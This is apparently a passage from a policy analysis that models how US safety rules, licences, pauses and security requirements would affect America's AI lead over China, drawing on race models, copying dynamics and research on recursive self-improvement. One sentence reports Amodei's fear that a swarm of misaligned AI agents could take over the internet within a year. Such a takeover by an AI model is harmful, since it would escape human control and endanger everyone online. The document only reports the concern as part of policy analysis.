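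| Licence to train | 1.7 months a year | 7.5 months a year | One-month halt after every six months of work (assumed) | Ten-month halt after every six months of work (assumed) |
| Unilateral pause | 2 to 3 days | 6 months | Six-week pretraining delay at one company (effect estimated by simulation) | Six-month halt at every American developer (assumed) |

Even if every estimate is set at its high value, the first four rules together would shorten the lead by about six weeks in the first year, which is a third of a four-month lead or a fifth of a seven-month one. Money accounts for only a day and a half of that loss. Most of the rest is the 27-day wait for tests.

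About seven of the ten days for publication duties come from the hypothetical slip. A developer can prevent such a slip by redacting the revealing sentence, since the state laws protect trade secrets.

The estimate for SL5 has a wide range because most of the delay depends on how many researchers have to work inside the secure network. The high estimate doesn't account for any theft that the security prevents, and it doesn't use the highest guess of what SL5 would cost in money. If protection took a third of a developer's budget, as the director of Palisade Research guessed in 2024, the spending alone would set the developer back by three months.

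### Licences and powers to block

A licence to train would stop work on every new model until the review ended. Where a cycle of work normally takes *G* months and the review adds *R*, the yearly loss is

months lost = 12 × *R* ÷ (*G* + *R*)

A three-month review added to each six-month cycle would delay a developer by four months a year and use up a seven-month lead in 21 months. A ten-month review would use it up in less than a year.

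Most of the blocking powers being discussed in Washington are weaker than a licensing requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators also want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

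Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a narrower version, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model, and could seek one only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A power to block causes little delay until someone uses it. If there is a 10% chance each year that the government stops all the leading developers for two months, the expected delay is 0.2 months a year, or six days. A licence with a two-month review would cause the full two-month delay even if every model passed.

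A delay to release may also shorten the American lead by less than the table suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American products. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the lead might barely change. If distillation gains China 6.5 months, as estimated, a ten-month review would shorten the lead by at least a net 3.5 months. The evidence for that estimate is thin, and the offset doesn't apply to a halt in training that leaves the best American models on sale.

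### How large a cost would erase the lead

The next table reverses the calculation. For each measure of the lead, it gives the delay, the rise in compute prices and the loss of speed that would each erase the lead on its own.

| Lead | Delay | Rise in the price of compute | Yearly cost to a developer of Anthropic's size | Loss of speed, over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest recorded lag, 4 months | 4 months | 71% | $8.5 billion | 17% |
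| Average lag, 7 months | 7 months | 156% | $19 billion | 29% |
| Capability scores, 9 points in December 2025 | 7.7 months | 181% | $22 billion | 32% |
| Internal models, about 9 months | 9 months | 234% | $28 billion | 38% |
| National computing, 5 times China's | 12 months | 400% | $48 billion | 50% |
| Leading developers' computing, 16 times China's | 21 months | 1,500% | $179 billion | 86% |

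To erase even the shortest of these leads, testing and audits would have to cost more than 100 times the high estimate, and the minimal programme under the state laws would have to cost about 6,000 times as much as it does. It is far easier to imagine a lead being lost to slower development. A company that lost a sixth of its speed to approvals would lose four months of its lead in two years, even if it spent little on compliance.

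Faster growth in compute would raise these thresholds. At IFP's growth rate, the price of compute would have to rise by 135% to erase four months of lead and by 345% to erase seven.

The lags in months measure how long ago American developers were at the level Chinese developers have reached now. What matters more for a pause is how long China would need to reach the level at which the Americans stopped, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. If the lag were seven months, Chinese developers would need ten months to catch up at 70% of the Americans' earlier speed, but less than seven if they moved faster than the Americans had by copying methods already shown to work.

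### An extra year or two

Amodei wants far more time than any existing rule would take. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. By pacing he means slower gains in capability, with outside evaluators confirming that safeguards are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

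A delay of one to two years is 1.7 to 3.4 times the average seven-month lead. Suppose American developers would reach a critical level in 24 months at their present pace, with China seven months behind. If the Americans take an extra year and China doesn't slow down, China gets there in month 31 and the Americans in month 36. If the Americans take two extra years, they arrive 17 months after China.

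Amodei accepts this limit. He writes, in a passage Qian quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. His plan therefore depends on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with China.

The companies need to coordinate because one that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals without slowing the industry much. They may need an antitrust waiver to agree on limits, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains. But an agreement that protects each company from its American rivals also slows all of them, so the national lead shrinks by the full amount of the slowdown.

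Only Chinese restraint or a larger lead can offset that. If China matches a share *m* of the slowdown, then

lead lost = slowdown × (1 − *m*)

If the United States leads by seven months, China would have to match 42% of a one-year US slowdown, or 71% of a two-year one, for the two countries to finish level. If the lead is 13 months, the United States could slow down alone for one year and still be ahead, but China would have to match 46% of a two-year slowdown for them to finish level.

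China's compliance with an agreement to slow AI development would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that the arms-control treaty Amodei takes as a model capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects an enormous incentive to defect from any broad agreement to slow down.

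Both governments first reacted with hostility. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes how Trump refused to slow down and a Chinese newspaper alleged that the plan was meant to preserve American dominance. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

The 60-to-90-day wait is much easier to fit within the present lead. On Lifland's figures, it would use up 3.5 to 5 months by the later milestone. That is at least half of a seven-month lead and could be all of a four-month one. Lifland thinks the wait gives far too little time. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement.

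In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend first extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks. They would have companies move resources away from the riskiest automated research only once that research passed a set threshold. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

ChinaTalk presents a more optimistic case for a unilateral slowdown, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If the leading American developers gave up half their compute, they would lose 3.25 months at IFP's growth rate, or 5.2 months if compute grew fivefold a year. Either loss is shorter than a seven-month lead, but both are well short of an extra year.

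Amodei also wants to widen the lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. According to Kumari, he expects those measures to work over the next three to five years. He fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

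## Conditions that would change the answer

The conversion of costs into lost lead assumed, for simplicity, that losing a month of progress has the same effect whenever it happens and that China's pace does not depend on America's. A short delay can matter far more than this if its timing is important, and less if China's pace does depend on America's.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, each better model helps to produce the next one sooner. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a growth law that, with the paper's numbers filled in, comes to

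pace = 0.0123 × 10^*F* × 2^(*t*/12)

*F* is capability, which runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. *t* is months since the start. The 10^*F* term makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start, and the last term comes from growing computing power. A developer at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

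The table shows a leader's progress along this path and that of a second developer six months behind. Capability is given as a percentage of the whole distance.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Capability lost by running two weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 49.3 | 17.8 | 31.5 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 100 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 13.5 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the gap in capability grows sevenfold. A two-week delay shrinks that gap by a tenth in month 6 and by almost a fifth in month 18, though the leader stays ahead in both cases. With acceleration, the leader gives up more capability for each week lost, but a two-week delay changes who leads only if the lead is already down to about two weeks. The wider gap matters most if the first country to finish could use its advantage to stop the other from catching up.

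Whether such a loop exists yet is disputed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude from a rough calculation that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff and computing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × 6.5 > 1

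The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 measures how strongly scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) respond to better algorithms. The middle number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point now raises productivity, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. The economists think the engineers overstated the gain, but also that the return per point has been rising.

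The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. The top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers is a twofold productivity gain. At that gain, the return per point is 4.4%, which is below both the original threshold and the 7% one.

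Developers sound more confident. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, but the claims are compatible with the economists' result. AI can do a great deal of research without causing runaway acceleration if good ideas get harder to find or there aren't enough chips for experiments. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed within a year, but this doesn't settle whether AI will cause runaway acceleration, because the company's spending on research computing had also grown about fivefold.

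### A follower that copies

Gan models the second simplification in another paper. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances by its own research at speed *a* and also copies a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap every month. As the gap closes, less is left to copy. If the leader stops completely, the follower therefore needs longer than the original lead to catch up:

months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

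where *u* is the follower's progress from copying, at the moment the leader stops, divided by its progress from its own research. If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, copying must supply 80% of the follower's progress. With a four-month lead the share is 94%, and with an eight-month lead 58%.

The same equations suggest that most of the damage from a short pause is temporary. If the leader were six months ahead, a six-week halt would shrink the gap by 21%. Once the leader resumed its old speed, the gap would widen again, because the follower would have less to copy and would move more slowly than before. The leader would regain half of the loss in about five months and four-fifths within a year. If the follower copied nothing, the halt would permanently shrink the gap by 23%.

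A longer pause is riskier because the follower's computing power keeps growing. In Gan's main example, where research can accelerate, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just stopped. If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, or 5.7 months if it resumes after two years. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. How much copying affects the leader's safety margin therefore depends on chip controls.

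These results are only as reliable as the twelve-month figure, which is another judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan used that figure to infer, rather than measure, the share of progress due to copying. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month lead, which suggests that copying plays a smaller role, but the evidence for this estimate is equally thin.

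Copying also depends on what the leader has shown. RAND's Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A rule that delays a demonstration therefore delays the start of that decline for anyone who learns from the product, but it doesn't affect cost declines that have other causes, such as better chips.

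Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools delay trailing developers for only a limited time. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a control that doubled a trailing developer's costs would hold it back for about 7.6 months. These tools also work best on actors who are unsure whether a capability is worth the price. A large Chinese developer with state support probably isn't one of them, so higher costs would delay it without making it give up.

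### What race models allow a leader

Economists and philosophers have also asked how cautious a leader can be when a rival might take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster equally bad for everyone.

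A team gets a payoff of 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − *e* from a rival's success, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its precautions to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It stays out of the race when the second is at least as large, so the leader can be as careful as

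*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

up to a maximum of 1. A longer lead or a less hostile rival permits more caution.

The model does not measure time in months, but months can be added if we assume that full precautions take a known time and partial ones take proportionally less. The table assumes a seven-month lead. Six weeks is the high estimate of the total time needed for publication, incident reports, tests and audits, and one and two years are the extra time Amodei would like.

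| Time that full precautions take | Lead divided by that time | Precautions at enmity 1 | Precautions at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 5.1 | All | All |
| 12 months | 0.58 | 58% | All |
| 24 months | 0.29 | 29% | 58% |

The US lead is easily large enough to absorb the delay from current rules, even at the highest level of enmity the model allows. Whether it could absorb longer delays depends on the actual level of enmity between the United States and China, which nobody has measured.

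A rule that imposed the same precautions on every team would never change who wins, because it would subtract the same amount from every score. If the rule bound only the leader and the rival took no precautions, the leader would lose whenever the required precautions exceeded Δ. American law roughly fits this second case because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, regulation is hard to extend beyond a country's borders.

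Race models give different answers on whether disclosure makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it raises the risk. With two teams, full enmity and a moderate spread of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everybody does, because a leader that sees a close rival takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the opposite. In their model, two companies adjust their speed continuously, and each can respond when it sees the other racing. The longer new capabilities stay hidden inside a company, the bigger the head start it can gain by cheating, and the harder restraint is to sustain. Their model seems closer to the present race, which has lasted for years and in which rivals watch each other's releases.

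In the same model, companies always race if the shared risk of disaster is low enough. If it is high enough, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never does. Between those levels, racing and slowing down can both be stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one worked example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, which is enough to make it race. If the rival would stop racing once it drew level, both would do better if the leader slowed down. The leader would still lose its lead, because the rival catches up before it stops racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

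In Gan's racing model, a safety rule reduces risk much less when developers have little room to slow down. If one rule set the pace for three American developers, and they cared only about their own profits and survival, they would take 69 months instead of 18. The modelled chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The extra 51 months is far longer than any estimate of the American lead. If the rule could add at most 12 months, perhaps because of a foreign rival, the chance would fall only to 47%.

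Some safety work might not slow the leader at all. A developer divides its chips between improving models, making them safer and serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that extra computing for safety doesn't delay new capabilities if it is taken from serving customers. Taking it from research does cause delay, but halving the computing used for research still leaves it at 71% of its original speed. In the paper's main example, customers give up services worth about two months of the 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

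The weak point is the assumption that the developer's stock of chips keeps growing however badly it treats its customers. A real developer needs revenue and confident investors to buy more chips. It may also have little computing to take from customers. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went on something other than serving paying customers.

None of these models provides measurements. The 75% starting risk, for instance, comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and changing it changes the results. The models are useful for identifying what to find out, such as how hostile the rivals are, how likely a shared disaster is, and whether each side can see the other's progress.

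*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced and chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, which suggests that a longer American lead could make Chinese developers less careful. People playing a game are a weak guide to how companies and governments behave, but the possibility matters if a disaster in China would also harm Americans.

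### Trust, accidents and China's own rules

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that rules could extend the American lead by increasing customers' trust in American AI, so that they adopt it sooner and bring in more money for chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an opposing pressure, since companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritize speed.

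Customers' behavior gives the trust argument little support. Some American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, even though several leading Chinese developers had published no safety framework. Hospitals and banks may be more demanding, but none of the evidence so far shows that a frontier safety law has won an American developer more customers.

Public hostility can slow data centre construction. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That is about $28 billion a year, or 4% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A law that removed this opposition would be worth having, but a policy on catastrophic risk won't reassure a neighbour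 who objects to a data centre's noise or electricity use.

The argument from accidents is better. A serious one could bring a long halt, so a rule that makes it less likely can save time on average. The rule breaks even when

reduction in the chance of a halt = delay from the rule ÷ length of the halt

A rule that causes a two-week delay has to reduce the chance of a six-month halt by about 8 percentage points to make up for that delay. The cost of the minimal programme under the state laws is equivalent to a 38-minute delay, so the programme only has to reduce the chance by one in 7,000.

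Halts of this kind have happened before, and they can help foreign rivals. American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. In 2019, the year the grounding began, Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing. Regulators had certified the aircraft before the crashes, so safety rules do not always prevent accidents.

AI's own record is mixed. Even without any new law, OpenAI lost 25 days of reinforcement learning on its leading models to incidents in 2026, so avoiding them would have saved time. But California's SB 53 was already in force and didn't prevent them. The political reaction hasn't been harsh so far, either. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. An accident that killed people might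 bring a much harsher response.

China's rules could also lengthen the American lead if they slow Chinese developers more than American rules slow American ones. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, two weeks after China's rules on generative AI took effect. In the simplest version of Gan's copying model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If a Chinese rule halved the speed of the follower's own research, catching up would take about 16 months.

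The 2023 rules are unlikely to have anything like that effect, because they cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt research that a company keeps internal. Chinese companies also seem to release new models faster than American ones do, which suggests that approvals don't delay them for long.
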